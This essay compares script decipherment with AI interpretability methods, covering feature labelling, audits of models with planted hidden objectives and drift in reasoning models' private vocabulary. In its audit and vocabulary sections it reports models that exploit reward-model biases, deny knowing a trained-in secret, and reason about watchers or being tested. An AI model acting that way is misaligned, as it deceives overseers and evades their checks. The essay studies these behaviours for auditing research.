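Tom Di Mino's reading of Linear A starts from a religious formula found at sanctuaries on Crete. AI Clambake explains that the formula's first word takes different forms at five sites and contains sign 301, which Linear B lacks. Di Mino gave the sign the value *na*. This produced *nawaya*, which he connects with the Semitic root N-W-Y, "to dwell". He takes the whole formula as a prayer to a goddess and has since proposed values for 40 signs and translations of 408 words. He used the programming tool Claude Code to search the inscriptions.

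The key step left Di Mino a good deal of choice, because with W and Y fixed, several first consonants give a real root. Hebrew has related roots meaning "to hope" (Q-W-Y) and "to drink one's fill" (R-W-Y), and either might suit a prayer accompanying a drink offering. The inscription that AI Clambake quotes also contains four instances of a different sign already read as *na*. A script can have two signs for similar sounds, as Linear B does in a few cases, but Di Mino would need to explain why this script does.

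Di Mino says that his work also gives values for five unread Linear B signs, and those values are easier to check than the rest of his proposal. Linear B records Greek, so scholars can put the values into the words where the signs occur and see whether Greek words or known names appear. This would test the values against evidence from outside the proposal, though few examples may survive.

Experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the proposal in June 2026. They do not seem to have published a verdict by early December, so the reading is neither confirmed nor refuted.

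### Five tests

Raghavendra lists five things that strengthen a decipherment, and each has a counterpart for feature labels.

| Test | For a script | For a feature label |
|---|---|---|
| Values fixed in advance | Publish the sign values, then try them on a new text | Write down the label and what it predicts, then run the experiment |
| Held-out texts | Read inscriptions that played no part in choosing the values | Predict where the feature will be active in texts the labeller never saw |
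| Rival readings | Fit other languages with equal effort | Give other labels as many revisions |
| Stability | Refit the values on different samples of the texts | Relabel from different examples and retrain the autoencoder |
| Outside facts | Compare with pictures, place names and archaeology | Compare with the effects of edits, the training data or a planted property |

The Pylos tablet met three of these conditions. Ventris had already fixed his sound values, had not used the tablet to work them out, and could check the result against the tablet's pictures. He had also spent years trying a rival reading, in Etruscan, that never worked. Raj was right to compare three languages, but Garlapati's result suggests that the comparison was not strict enough.

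### Predictions from a translated activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a description from a natural language autoencoder by editing it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a rhyming couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line suggested that it was already planning to use *rabbit* as the rhyme. They changed *rabbit* to *mouse*, *habit* to *house* and *carrots* to *cheese* throughout the description. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, subtracted the original from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the line.

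If the description was right, the second line should now end with a different rhyme. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped using *rabbit*, and its most common endings became *mouse* and *house*. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This supports the idea that the model was planning its rhyme, because a change at the end of one line affected the end of the next. It doesn't confirm everything in the description, which included the invented line about a white jacket. If the researchers had changed the jacket to a red coat and added that difference strongly enough, the model might have started writing about red coats. A successful edit shows that the new direction can affect the output, but it doesn't establish that the original claim was true. Editing the false claims as well as the plausible ones would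 help researchers judge whether a successful edit is evidence for a claim.

The team's work on unexpected language switches provides another kind of test. In the Russian case, the prompt mentioned vodka, an obvious possible cause, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. They then examined five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions consistently mentioned the right language well before the model used it. The researchers later found faulty training examples, which provided independent evidence, much like the pictures at Pylos.

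### Scoring labels on unseen texts

A language model can score a feature's label by using it to predict which texts activate the feature. The hit rate is the share of active texts that the model correctly identifies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of inactive texts that it wrongly marks as active.

Most tests use equal numbers of active and inactive texts, which can make a label look much more precise than it is. Suppose a label has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On a balanced set, it is right 92.5% of the time. But if the feature is active in only one text in 1,000, then 100,000 texts include 100 active ones. The label fits 90 of those and 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the texts that fit the label activate the feature.

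Such a label may be enough for a researcher who wants a rough idea of what a feature does, but it should not be used to describe what a safety monitor detects, because it covers too many inputs that don't activate the feature.

### Competing labels and repeated runs

A high score is weak evidence for a label until somebody has tried other labels. In a fair comparison, each labeller sees the same examples and can revise the label the same number of times. The researcher then looks at the texts on which the labels make different predictions. Suppose two labels make the same prediction for 960 of 1,000 texts and are right about 894 of those. On the other 40, the first label is right 34 times and the second 6 times. Their overall scores look close, at 92.8% and 90%, but the 40 disputed texts are clear evidence for the first.

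The labellers should also be as independent as possible. The 1857 translators worked separately but shared many sign values, and labellers based on the same language model may likewise share assumptions. For example, two natural language autoencoders could agree on a false description because both learned it from the same model's summaries. Training one of them on summaries from an unrelated model would make their agreement more informative. Researchers could also ask each labeller to mark doubtful claims in advance, then check whether the labellers' disagreements fall on those claims.

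Researchers have to test the stability of the label and the feature separately. To test the label, they draw new samples of texts that activate the feature and have the labeller start again. To test the feature, they retrain the autoencoder from different random starting values and look for a direction close to the old one. A missing match doesn't prove that the feature was spurious, since autoencoders trained on the same data can differ in most of their features. A match doesn't prove that the label is right either, because the same feature can appear in every run and get the same wrong label each time.

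### Models with a planted property

Interpretability researchers, unlike decipherers, can create a case where they know the answer. One team trains a model to have a hidden property and confirms that the property affects the model's behaviour. Another team investigates the model without knowing what the property is and writes down its conclusion. The organisers then compare that conclusion with the property.

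Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a well-known audit of this kind in 2025, on the model whose hidden objective was to score well with reward models. It had learned about the reward models' supposed biases from invented documents. It exploited some of these biases without having been trained to do so, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective and not just a list of habits. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective. The fourth team, which did not, could only talk to the model and had no access to its internals or training data.

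Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same model to AI agents. Agents without the training data failed in most attempts, even with natural language autoencoders, so an auditor who relied on one attempt would usually miss the problem.

Interpreting a success rate also requires a false-alarm rate, measured on models with nothing planted in them. If auditors report a hidden aim in 8 of 10 altered models and in 5 of 10 ordinary ones, such a report is only 1.6 times as likely for an altered model as for an ordinary one. Telling auditors that every model has a hidden aim would mask this weakness, because they would always have a reason to keep looking.

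Planted properties may be easier to find than natural ones. Julian Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on a narrow subject leaves traces in its activations even when it processes unrelated text. A tool that detects such traces could find a planted property in an audit but miss a tendency that developed gradually during ordinary training. Auditors should also try simpler methods. Also in 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. In most of their settings, the best way to extract the secret was to write the beginning of the model's answer, which requires no interpretability tool.

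### An audit of one label

In an invented audit, a labelling model reads texts that activate a feature and labels the feature "apologies". Before testing the label, the researcher writes down two predictions. The feature should be active when somebody apologises, whatever else the text is about, and removing it should make the model being studied apologise less often.

The researcher first tests the label "apologies" on 400 held-out texts, half of which activate the feature. The label correctly picks out 164 of the active texts and wrongly picks out 14 of the inactive ones, so it is right 87.5% of the time. It passes this test because a label borrowed from another feature is right only about half of the time.

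A second labeller, allowed the same number of revisions, suggests "declining a request". This label is right on 88.5% of the same 400 texts, which is too close to the first label's score to choose between them. The texts are mostly business letters, and companies that decline a request usually apologise as well. The researcher therefore writes 200 new texts in which apologies and refusals do not occur together.

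| Type of text | Number | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Apologises and declines a request | 50 | 47 |
| Declines without apologising | 50 | 41 |
| Apologises without declining | 50 | 9 |
| Does neither | 50 | 3 |

"Apologies" gives the right answer for 112 of these texts, or 56%, and "declining a request" for 176, or 88%. The original label fails.

The "apologies" label does better on stability. Given ten new samples of business letters that activate the feature, the first labeller chooses "apologies" eight times. Four out of five retrained autoencoders also contain a feature that points in nearly the same direction. But the label is wrong for those four features too, since they are active on an average of 40 of the 50 texts that decline without apologising and only 8 of the 50 that apologise without declining.

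Finally, the researcher gives the model 100 letters from customers whose parcels arrived late and who want a refund they aren't entitled to. The model replies to each letter three times, once without an edit, once with the feature removed, and once with a random direction removed at the same strength.

| | Apologises for the delay | Declines the refund |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 96 | 94 |
| Feature removed | 93 | 58 |
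| Random direction removed | 95 | 92 |

Removing the feature hardly affects the apologies, so the second prediction fails too. But it makes the model much more likely to grant refunds, which supports the rival label.

The researcher can't adopt the label "declining a request" on this evidence, because the 200 test texts were written with that label in mind. So the researcher keeps this label fixed and asks a colleague to collect 100 texts from other sources. The feature is active on 43 of the 50 texts in which the writer turns down a request, but on only 6 of the 50 in which a parliament rejects a petition. The label is therefore still too broad, and "the writer declines a request" would be closer.

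## Reading text that models write in altered or invented language

Interpretability researchers mostly work on lists of numbers, but models also write text, and some of it needs deciphering. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can drift from ordinary English. Agents trained to cooperate invent codes. Image and language models also respond to some apparent gibberish as if it were words. In Gelb and Whiting's classification, drifting English starts as a known language in a known script, and only some of its words become unknown, while the agents' codes are unknown in both language and script.

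### Ordinary words in unusual senses

Companies train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so it does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes a small model that wrote about the cost of a dog when the problem gave only the cost of grooming it. The paper also cites "Claudish", a nickname for the style of Anthropic's Claude models. In Claudish, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge. A programmer can work that out, because *land* is existing jargon for merging code.

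The reasoning of OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, is harder to read and contains phrases such as "vantage illusions parted". *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that the word *marinade* was over 8,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as in ordinary human text, even on dull science problems.

Counting words makes *marinade* easy to find, but not ordinary words whose meaning has changed. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked the words *reward*, *watchers*, *scoreboard* and *aggregator* across saved copies of o3 from successive stages of training. They labelled whether each use referred to something in the test scenario or outside it, such as a system that might be grading the model. The words were rare early in training, but later became more common and more often referred to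 something outside the scenario. Spotting these words took extensive reading by hand.

The evaluation group METR reported that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being tested but named the wrong tester, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or testing, much as some people call any vacuum cleaner a *hoover*, so this may not have been a mistake.

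Such a reading can be too narrow if it relies on context alone. 1a3orn takes *watchers* to mean people who might read the reasoning. But the quoted passage gives "they might run tests" as o3's reason for looking plausible to watchers, which would apply equally well to automated watchers.

### Private sense, leftover or noise

o3's odd words may have stable private meanings that help the model think, or they may be leftovers of training. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt a little more likely, including words that contributed nothing. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who keeps wearing the socks from a winning game. The typology also includes deliberate concealment, but o3 used *marinade* slightly less often in alignment tests, where a model would have the most reason to hide something, than in science problems.

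OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one habit left over from training to its source, though the habit appeared in answers rather than reasoning. It reports that *goblin* became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of *goblin*. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, a reward signal meant to encourage that personality tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to answers without the personality. This explains why the word became more common, but it had kept its ordinary meaning.

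A model can also pick up a word from its training text. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced *wait*, which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. They examined 18 models that hardly used the word before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the models' accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one took up the word. In another model, OLMo-3, *wait* rose from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per thousand tokens before reinforcement learning, in a stage of training on data that included written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then made the word about 2.5 times as common and reduced the share of uses followed by a comma from 88.9% to 37.5%.

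To find out what *wait* signals, the team planted an arithmetic error in some half-finished solutions, left matching copies correct, and had OLMo-3 continue both.

| | *Wait* after an error | *Wait* after correct steps | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 2.4 |
| Afterwards | 73.7% | 25.4% | 2.9 |

*Wait* became better evidence of an error, but it also appeared more often after correct steps. If one step in ten were wrong, only about a quarter of the *wait*s would follow an error, so translating *wait* as "I have found a mistake" would usually be wrong.

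Apparent shorthand can be an imitation too. *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, a blog post, examines the reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model whose training penalised length. The model drops verbs and spaces and shortens the names of animals. A language invented for efficiency should not take more tokens than English, but *Dg* takes two tokens where *Dog* takes one, and writing out the words in a 92-token passage reduced it to 89. The model also wrote a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds like the right one, a typical slip for people who type Chinese by sound. That suggests it was imitating people's hasty notes. Like the scribes' misspellings that helped Ventris, the slip shows how somebody produced the original text.

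In a reply to the post, a researcher who had worked on the o3 transcripts objected that nobody was claiming the language was entirely new, only that familiar words drift in meaning. The researcher attributed o3's long loops of repeated words mostly to later safety training, but said the changes in meaning predated it. If so, *watchers* may have a meaning particular to o3 even though the loops are a by-product of safety training, and no single explanation will cover all of o3's odd text.

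Some strange text is noise. In 2025 Arun Jose reported that the reasoning of another DeepSeek model, R1, was often illegible. The blog post *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of the experiment through a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no response scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported 29.4% above 7. The model also answered more questions correctly, so the original host had probably set it up badly. Jose accepted that this had contaminated the results. Epigraphers run the same risk when they work from an inaccurate drawing of an inscription.

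### Replacing the strange words

A researcher can test these explanations by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue from there. They predict different results:

| If the odd word... | Replace it with a plain synonym | Replace it with an unrelated word | Delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a private sense that the model uses | Little change | Different or worse answers | Different or worse answers |
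| is useful filler, whatever its meaning | Little change | Little change | Worse answers |
| is a leftover with no function | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The middle row is based on 1a3orn's suggestion that a stretch of nonsense might help a model break out of a repetitive line of thought. 1a3orn also expects a working private language to follow a version of Zipf's law. Following the law would be weak evidence of meaning, since the meaningless sequences from the memory game also had word-like frequencies.

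Outsiders can't edit o3's raw reasoning, so some users have put its odd words into prompts. One user found that o3 ignored them but reacted to random replacements. Another tried the same prompts and some near-synonyms, and got a much less clear result. Neither test shows what the words do in the model's own reasoning, where they may work differently.

Mixed languages are easier to study, because the foreign words usually keep their dictionary senses. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested a model that switches between Chinese and English. Restricting it to Chinese on Chinese prompts lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on one set of mathematics problems, but raised it on a set of Chinese exam questions. So switching can help or hurt, but it doesn't seem to be random. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025)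 found that the mix of scripts in the written reasoning closely matched the mix in the model's internal representations.

Deletion results are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Quanta Magazine describes a study in which models performed almost as well after researchers removed half of their reasoning, so getting the same answer without *marinade* is weak evidence that the word meant nothing. A different answer is ambiguous too, because the edited passage no longer looks like the model's usual writing, and that alone might lower its accuracy. Deleting the same number of ordinary words would give a baseline for both cases.

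Sullivan and Koller measured drift without interpreting individual words. They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on arithmetic problems, either by reinforcement learning or on worked examples. They then cut off each model's reasoning at various points and had three other models guess that model's final answer without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were less accurate when the reasoning came from the versions trained by reinforcement learning than when it came from those trained on worked examples. The difference was almost zero for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems.

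Llama and Gemma models from other runs of the same reinforcement learning also scored lower at following the reasoning than their counterparts trained on worked examples. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifts in its own direction. If they are right, a glossary for one model may not work for another, even with the same training. But reasoning that skips steps would also be hard to follow, so low scores don't show that any word has changed meaning.

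### Codes between trained agents

Agents that learn to communicate from scratch have no English to drift from. The method that Andreas and colleagues proposed for such agents uses the belief that a message produces in a listener:

β(z, b) = p(a | z, b) = p(z | a) p(a, b) ÷ Σₐ′ p(z | a′) p(a′, b)

Here z is the message, a is the speaker's situation and b is the listener's, and p(z | a) is how often a speaker in situation a sends z. The formula is Bayes' rule, and β gives the probability of each situation the speaker might be in.

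Suppose two simulated cars meet at a crossing, and the listener thinks the other car is equally likely to cross or stop. Agents about to cross send message 17 in 80% of cases, and agents about to stop send it in 20%. After message 17, the probability that the other car will cross is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. Human drivers say "going" in 40% of cases before they cross and 10% before they stop, which also gives 0.8. The two signals are equivalent here, although people use theirs half as often. If people say "hello" equally often in both cases, hearing it leaves the probability at 0.5.

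The method measures the gap between two beliefs as Σ p ln(p ÷ q), where p and q are the probabilities the first and second beliefs give to each situation. The gap between message 17 and "going" is 0. The gap between message 17 and "hello" is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.19, so "going" is the better translation.

A good translation has to lead to the same beliefs as the original across contexts. On a road with no turnings, "I'm going straight on" and "I'm not stopping" lead to the same belief. At an ordinary junction they don't, because a car that isn't stopping might turn. Comparing beliefs also avoids an ambiguity in the vervet experiments, where two calls might have seemed equivalent only because they required the same response. For example, two messages can both make a driver brake but produce different beliefs about why.

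The method needs a list of possible situations and a record of which messages agents send in each. Researchers can compile these for cars at a crossing, but not for o3's use of the word *watchers*, which can appear in reasoning about almost anything. The method also assumes that listeners update their beliefs roughly according to Bayes' rule.

This gives a dictionary of whole messages. If a code is compositional, a decipherer can also read messages that nobody has recorded. Suppose 7-2 means a red circle, 7-5 a red square and 3-2 a blue circle. Then 3-5 should mean a blue square. Kober's and Ventris's grids gave the same kind of prediction.

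Later work found that agents develop compositional codes under some conditions but not others. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel (2018), whose simple agents invented compositional codes while learning to achieve goals together. But in 2017 Satwik Kottur and colleagues found that agents with a large vocabulary could describe objects successfully in codes that didn't divide into meaningful parts. The agents developed a compositional code when the researchers restricted both the vocabulary and one agent's memory. In 2020 Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that codes could work for new combinations of properties without being compositional by the usual measures. So an agent's success with new objects doesn't show that its messages have parts a decipherer could read.

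Expectations based on human languages can also mislead. Chaabouni and colleagues reported in 2019 that agents gave their longest messages to the most common inputs, whereas people tend to shorten common words.

### The supposed vocabulary of DALL-E 2

*Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022) proposed that OpenAI's image generator had a private vocabulary. Daras and Dimakis asked it for pictures that contained writing, such as farmers discussing vegetables with subtitles, then used the gibberish in the pictures as new prompts. *Apoploe vesrreaitais* seemed to mean birds, and *Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons* sometimes seemed to mean bugs or pests. When they joined the two with the word *eating*, they got pictures of birds eating bugs.

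The combined prompt looked like good evidence because it used both readings in a new sentence, but the readings did worse when other people varied the prompts. Benjamin Hilton reported that adding a style such as "3D render" or "cartoon" to the supposed phrase for bugs could produce unrelated subjects, whereas a phrase that meant bugs should still produce bugs in those styles.

The link with birds may have been real but had a simpler cause than a hidden language. The model splits unfamiliar strings into fragments, and *apo* and *plo* also begin Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of two bird families. Later in 2022, Raphaël Millière showed that made-up strings can evoke a subject. He joined pieces of words for the same thing in several languages, and image generators often drew that thing.

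Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) found in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* that DALL-E 2 didn't always give even a real word a single meaning or role. It could draw both senses of an ambiguous noun in one picture, or use one word both as an object and as a description of another object. The paper didn't test the invented strings, but its results make a vocabulary with one fixed meaning per string less plausible. The original claim, that the string "sometimes" produced bugs, also needed a measure of how often it did so, compared with random gibberish of the same length.

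### Steps that carry over unchanged

Researchers can study text that models write in altered language much as they would study an inscription. They can check the copy, collect every use of a word, try replacing it with other words, test a reading on new text, and decide what counts as a unit. In one set of o3 transcripts, 100 of the 114 uses of *marinade* came in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". An epigrapher would treat a phrase that regular as a formula and look for the function of the whole phrase before trying to translate each word.

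Researchers can also make something close to a bilingual text. Sullivan and Koller cite work from 2026 in which language models compressed passages into a form that people couldn't read but models still could. The researchers had the originals, so anyone proposing a reading of the compressed version could check it against them. When a model's reasoning drifts away from plain English, there is no original, but the reasoning of an earlier saved copy might be a partial substitute if that copy solved the same problems in plainer English. The two copies might solve a problem differently, so their texts would correspond only loosely, but the Rosetta Stone helped scholars read Egyptian even though its Greek and Egyptian texts don't match word for word.

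A model's language can change within a single training run, so the date of a text matters more than usual. Scholars of Linear B can often combine tablets from different decades, but an interpretation of *watchers* based on one saved copy of o3 may be wrong for the next one.

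## Where the comparison misleads

Scribes wrote Linear B tablets for other officials to read, and a vervet's alarm call changes what other monkeys do, but only later parts of the same network use an activation. This difference matters because having readers helps make a script decipherable.

### Activations have no readers

A palace official could read a tablet only if he and the scribe had learned the same signs. The signs therefore had to be few enough to teach and distinct enough to tell apart, and decipherers rely on both properties.

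A scribe who exchanged two signs without telling anyone would have confused the other people in the palace who read them. Training can exchange two numbers in a network's activations without causing errors, because it adjusts the part that produces an activation together with the parts that use it. In the earlier toy example, *dogs* had the activation (5, 2.5, 1), and the plural direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) gave it a score of 5. Suppose someone swaps the first two numbers in every activation, and also swaps the weights that use them. *Dogs* becomes (2.5, 5, 1), the direction becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the score is still 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 5 = 5. The network's output stays the same for every text.

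The best reply is that later layers constrain earlier ones in some of the ways that readers constrain a writer. Their weights are the same for every text, so they couldn't use a plural direction that changed at random from one sentence to the next. Conklin defends the comparison with language on similar grounds. People learn a language from a limited number of sentences and can then understand new ones, and a network also has to learn from a sample and handle new inputs. Both tasks favour regular systems, though Conklin grants that language and a network's representations are clearly distinct. This is a good reason to expect consistency within a network, but not to expect a short list of units that people can easily tell apart.

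### Information or influence

Biologists disagree about whether even animal signals contain messages. In *Redefining animal signaling*, Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010) objected that most definitions of a signal depend on "encoded information", which nobody had properly defined. Shannon's measure captures how well one event predicts another, not what either means, so it doesn't supply the missing definition. Owren and colleagues proposed defining signalling as the use of specialised body parts or behaviour to influence what another animal does. Under this definition, the receiver's response need not have evolved for that purpose or benefit the receiver.

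Male túngara frogs attract females with a whine, to which they sometimes add a "chuck". The chuck makes the call more attractive, even to females of species whose males never produce it. Those females can't have evolved their preference in order to decode chucks. The chuck is strongest at the frequencies to which one organ in the female's inner ear is most sensitive, so males seem to have exploited a sensitivity that already existed.

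Owren and colleagues also reinterpret the vervet alarms. Infant vervets give recognisable alarms before they know how to respond to them, and may freeze or run to their mothers when they hear one. Children, by contrast, usually understand a word before they say it. So vervet callers and listeners may not share a code. The listeners could simply learn which predators tend to accompany which sounds.

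Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues (2010), in *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication*, defended the older view. They argued that if a signal gave receivers no useful information on average, selection would favour animals that ignored it, and callers would then gain nothing by calling. They also cited experiments on Diana monkeys, which normally answer a leopard's growl with their own leopard alarm. The monkeys don't answer the growl if they have already heard another Diana monkey's leopard alarm from the same area, but they do if they heard an eagle alarm instead. A growl and a leopard alarm sound very different, so the effect of the sounds alone can't explain why hearing the alarm stops the monkeys from answering the growl.

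The philosopher Andrea Scarantino takes a middle position in *Animal communication between information and influence* (2010), which distinguishes the way smoke means fire from the way a sentence means something. Smoke carries information about fire only because the two reliably go together. Scarantino calls this natural information, and it requires no code and no intention to inform. An alarm call can carry natural information about leopards even if the caller is merely frightened, as long as leopards reliably cause that kind of fear. A commentary, *Animal Signals Carry Information Without Encoding It*, accepts the criticism of encoding but rejects the conclusion that signals carry no information.

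Earlier layers change what later layers compute without needing to send a message, and activation edits measure that influence directly. The influence view therefore seems to suit activations better than the alternative, but the frog example depends on the male and female having separate interests. A male gains by attracting a female even if she would do better with another mate. Training adjusts all the layers of a network to reduce the same error, so no layer is trained to benefit at another's expense. This makes the argument about useless signals stronger for networks than for animals. If later layers rely heavily on an activation, it probably carried information that helped with the training task.

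A researcher can still make a feature influence a model's output without carrying information about the input. Fixing the Golden Gate Bridge feature far above its normal range did this. It exploited a sensitivity the model already had, much as the frogs' chuck call exploits an existing sensitivity in its listeners.

Most of what researchers can show about a feature is its natural information (what it correlates with) and its influence, but natural information can't be false. Suppose a plural feature is active on the singular noun *physics*. If the feature carries only natural information, this activation slightly weakens its correlation with plurals but isn't an error. To call it an error, a researcher has to show that later layers use the feature to handle plurals, for instance by finding that it makes the model write "physics are".

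### Reading a state and explaining a computation

Decipherers have largely finished once people can read the texts. Nobody expects them to explain what happened in a scribe's head between counting two tripods and writing *ti-ri-po-de*. Interpretability researchers do have to explain the equivalent process in a network, from input to output.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply the neuroscientist David Marr's framework, which describes a system at three levels, and illustrate it with a cash register. The first level is the register's function, which is to add. The second is the way it represents numbers, such as in decimal or binary digits, and the procedure it uses to add them. The third is the gears or circuits that carry out the procedure.

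Someone who deciphered the dials inside a decimal register could read 27 and 15 going in and 42 coming out. One machine might add 7 and 5, carry 1 and then add the tens. Another might start at 27 and count up 15 times. The readings would be the same for both, but if the units dial could no longer affect the tens dial, the first machine would give 32 and the second 22.

Something similar happened when Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the language model GPT-J in 2022 so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes how the edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. Anyone who translated the edited state as "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would have expected it to do both. The edit seems to have changed what the model retrieves when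 it starts from the tower, but not when it starts from the city.

Knowing the mechanism without knowing what its parts represent is no better. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues point out that this map was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. Nobody could describe how a register carries without knowing that its dials stand for digits. So decipherment is necessary for the explanation but is only part of it. It may be enough for some purposes. A safety monitor, for example, might only need to know that a model is planning something, not how.

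### Plenty of data, few known answers

Much of decipherment consists of methods for making up for missing evidence. Alice Kober sorted index cards because she couldn't ask a scribe to write the feminine form of a word. An interpretability researcher can write the missing sentence and run the network on it, or edit the network, so it makes little sense to rely on Kober's indirect methods when a direct experiment takes a minute.

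However, researchers can have unlimited data and still have few known answers. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. They built probes that read the contents of each square from the network's activations. When they edited an activation so that a black tile on one square became white, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. They could label the training examples for the probes because the board can be worked out from the moves. Reliable labelled examples are nearly as scarce as bilingual tablets for questions such as whether a model had a plan that it never wrote down, because nobody can work out the answer from a transcript.

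Having more units to search also produces more coincidences. If a unit with no real connection to a property still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing to track it, the expected number of false matches is 0.009 among 90 Linear B signs and 100 among a million features. A researcher who searches a large feature dictionary for the best match therefore needs a much stricter threshold than an epigrapher, or a separate test on new text.

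### Concepts that people may lack

Decipherers assume that people much like themselves wrote the texts, but nobody can simply presume that a neural network is like us. Decipherers expect names, gods and lists of goods, and reject readings that would make no sense for a palace or a temple. Quine's imaginary translator also assumes this likeness. *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), a set of excerpts from Quine's work, includes the remark that the speakers' minds are "presumed to be pretty much like our own".

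Pierucci and colleagues base their argument on the difference between identifying a representation and interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can say how to find it, find it again in new contexts, and edit it with consistent effects. They have interpreted it only when they can also express what it represents in human concepts. In one invented example, a feature is active on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "An expectation that is later revised" roughly describes all four cases, but the model might be using a more precise distinction that people have no concept for.

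Most current methods would probably miss such a case. Probes and contrasting prompts start from a property the researcher already has in mind, and researchers usually judge autoencoder features by whether they can name them. Pierucci and colleagues compare the result to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found aliens in so large a universe. A method that can find only human concepts will find them whether or not the model also has nonhuman ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a long list of familiar features is no evidence either way.

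They also have a mathematical argument. Treat a property as a set of internal states, namely the states that have it. People write descriptions as finite strings of symbols, so one could number all possible descriptions, starting with the shortest. That gives a numbered list of every property anyone could describe. Now suppose there are infinitely many states, and construct a new property by reversing the list's diagonal:

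| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First property on the list | **yes** | no | yes |
| Second property | yes | **no** | no |
| Third property | no | yes | **yes** |
| New property | no | yes | no |

The new property differs from the first listed property on state 1, from the second on state 2, and so on. It therefore isn't on the list, and no finite description specifies it. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, and it is sound.

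The existence of properties that no finite description can pick out does not show that neural networks use concepts beyond human understanding. The same argument would apply to a thermometer if its mercury could stand at infinitely many heights, and nobody concludes that thermometers use such concepts. The weights of a real network are also a finite list of digits, so they are a finite description of everything the network computes. For example, "the states in which this part of the network outputs more than 3" picks out a property exactly, even if nobody knows what it represents. A real network therefore could not use a property that no finite description can pick out.

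Pierucci and colleagues don't claim that the argument shows any such property in a trained model. They call most of the possible properties arbitrary and treat which ones a model uses as an empirical question. They also point out that a real network has a finite number of states, N, and so has 2^N properties, each of which someone could in principle describe by listing states. The lists would be extremely long. For example, two numbers stored with 8 bits each have 65,536 possible states and 2^65,536 properties. Descriptions of up to 100 characters, chosen from 30 symbols, could cover at most about 2^491 of them. Counting can't settle the main question, which is whether a model uses any property too complicated for people to grasp.

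Language models learn mainly from human writing. To predict that writing, a model has to track many of the things people write about, and later training favours the answers people prefer. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a model's concepts should therefore overlap substantially with human ones.

A model could benefit from tracking a mixture of pronouns, clause lengths and rare words that marks text from one website. People have no word for that mixture, but they could describe it once somebody had found it. Similarly, English speakers can see the difference between light and dark blue, even though they lack the separate basic words that Russian has for them. A model's distinction would be beyond us only if it resisted description even after long study. Pierucci and colleagues offer only hypothetical examples of such a distinction, and there is no confirmed case.

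One proposal is to look for structures that researchers can find repeatedly and edit with consistent effects, but whose labels remain weak or unstable. A badly chosen unit would also pass this test. In the toy example, the direction halfway between plural and animal is (0.99, 0.14, 0). Edits along it would have consistent effects, but labellers would hesitate between "plural" and "animal". Researchers should therefore also try hard to break a candidate into familiar parts, and accept it only if they can't.

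Researchers can number such a candidate and keep studying it, as decipherers do with signs they can't read. Chalmers likewise thinks a record of an AI system's states should allow for contents that no sentence of ours expresses, and that the record may need new notation for them.

### Tablets do not react

The text on a tablet stays the same whatever scholars write about it. A language model, however, can respond to a test while the test is running, and developers can later train the model on the result.

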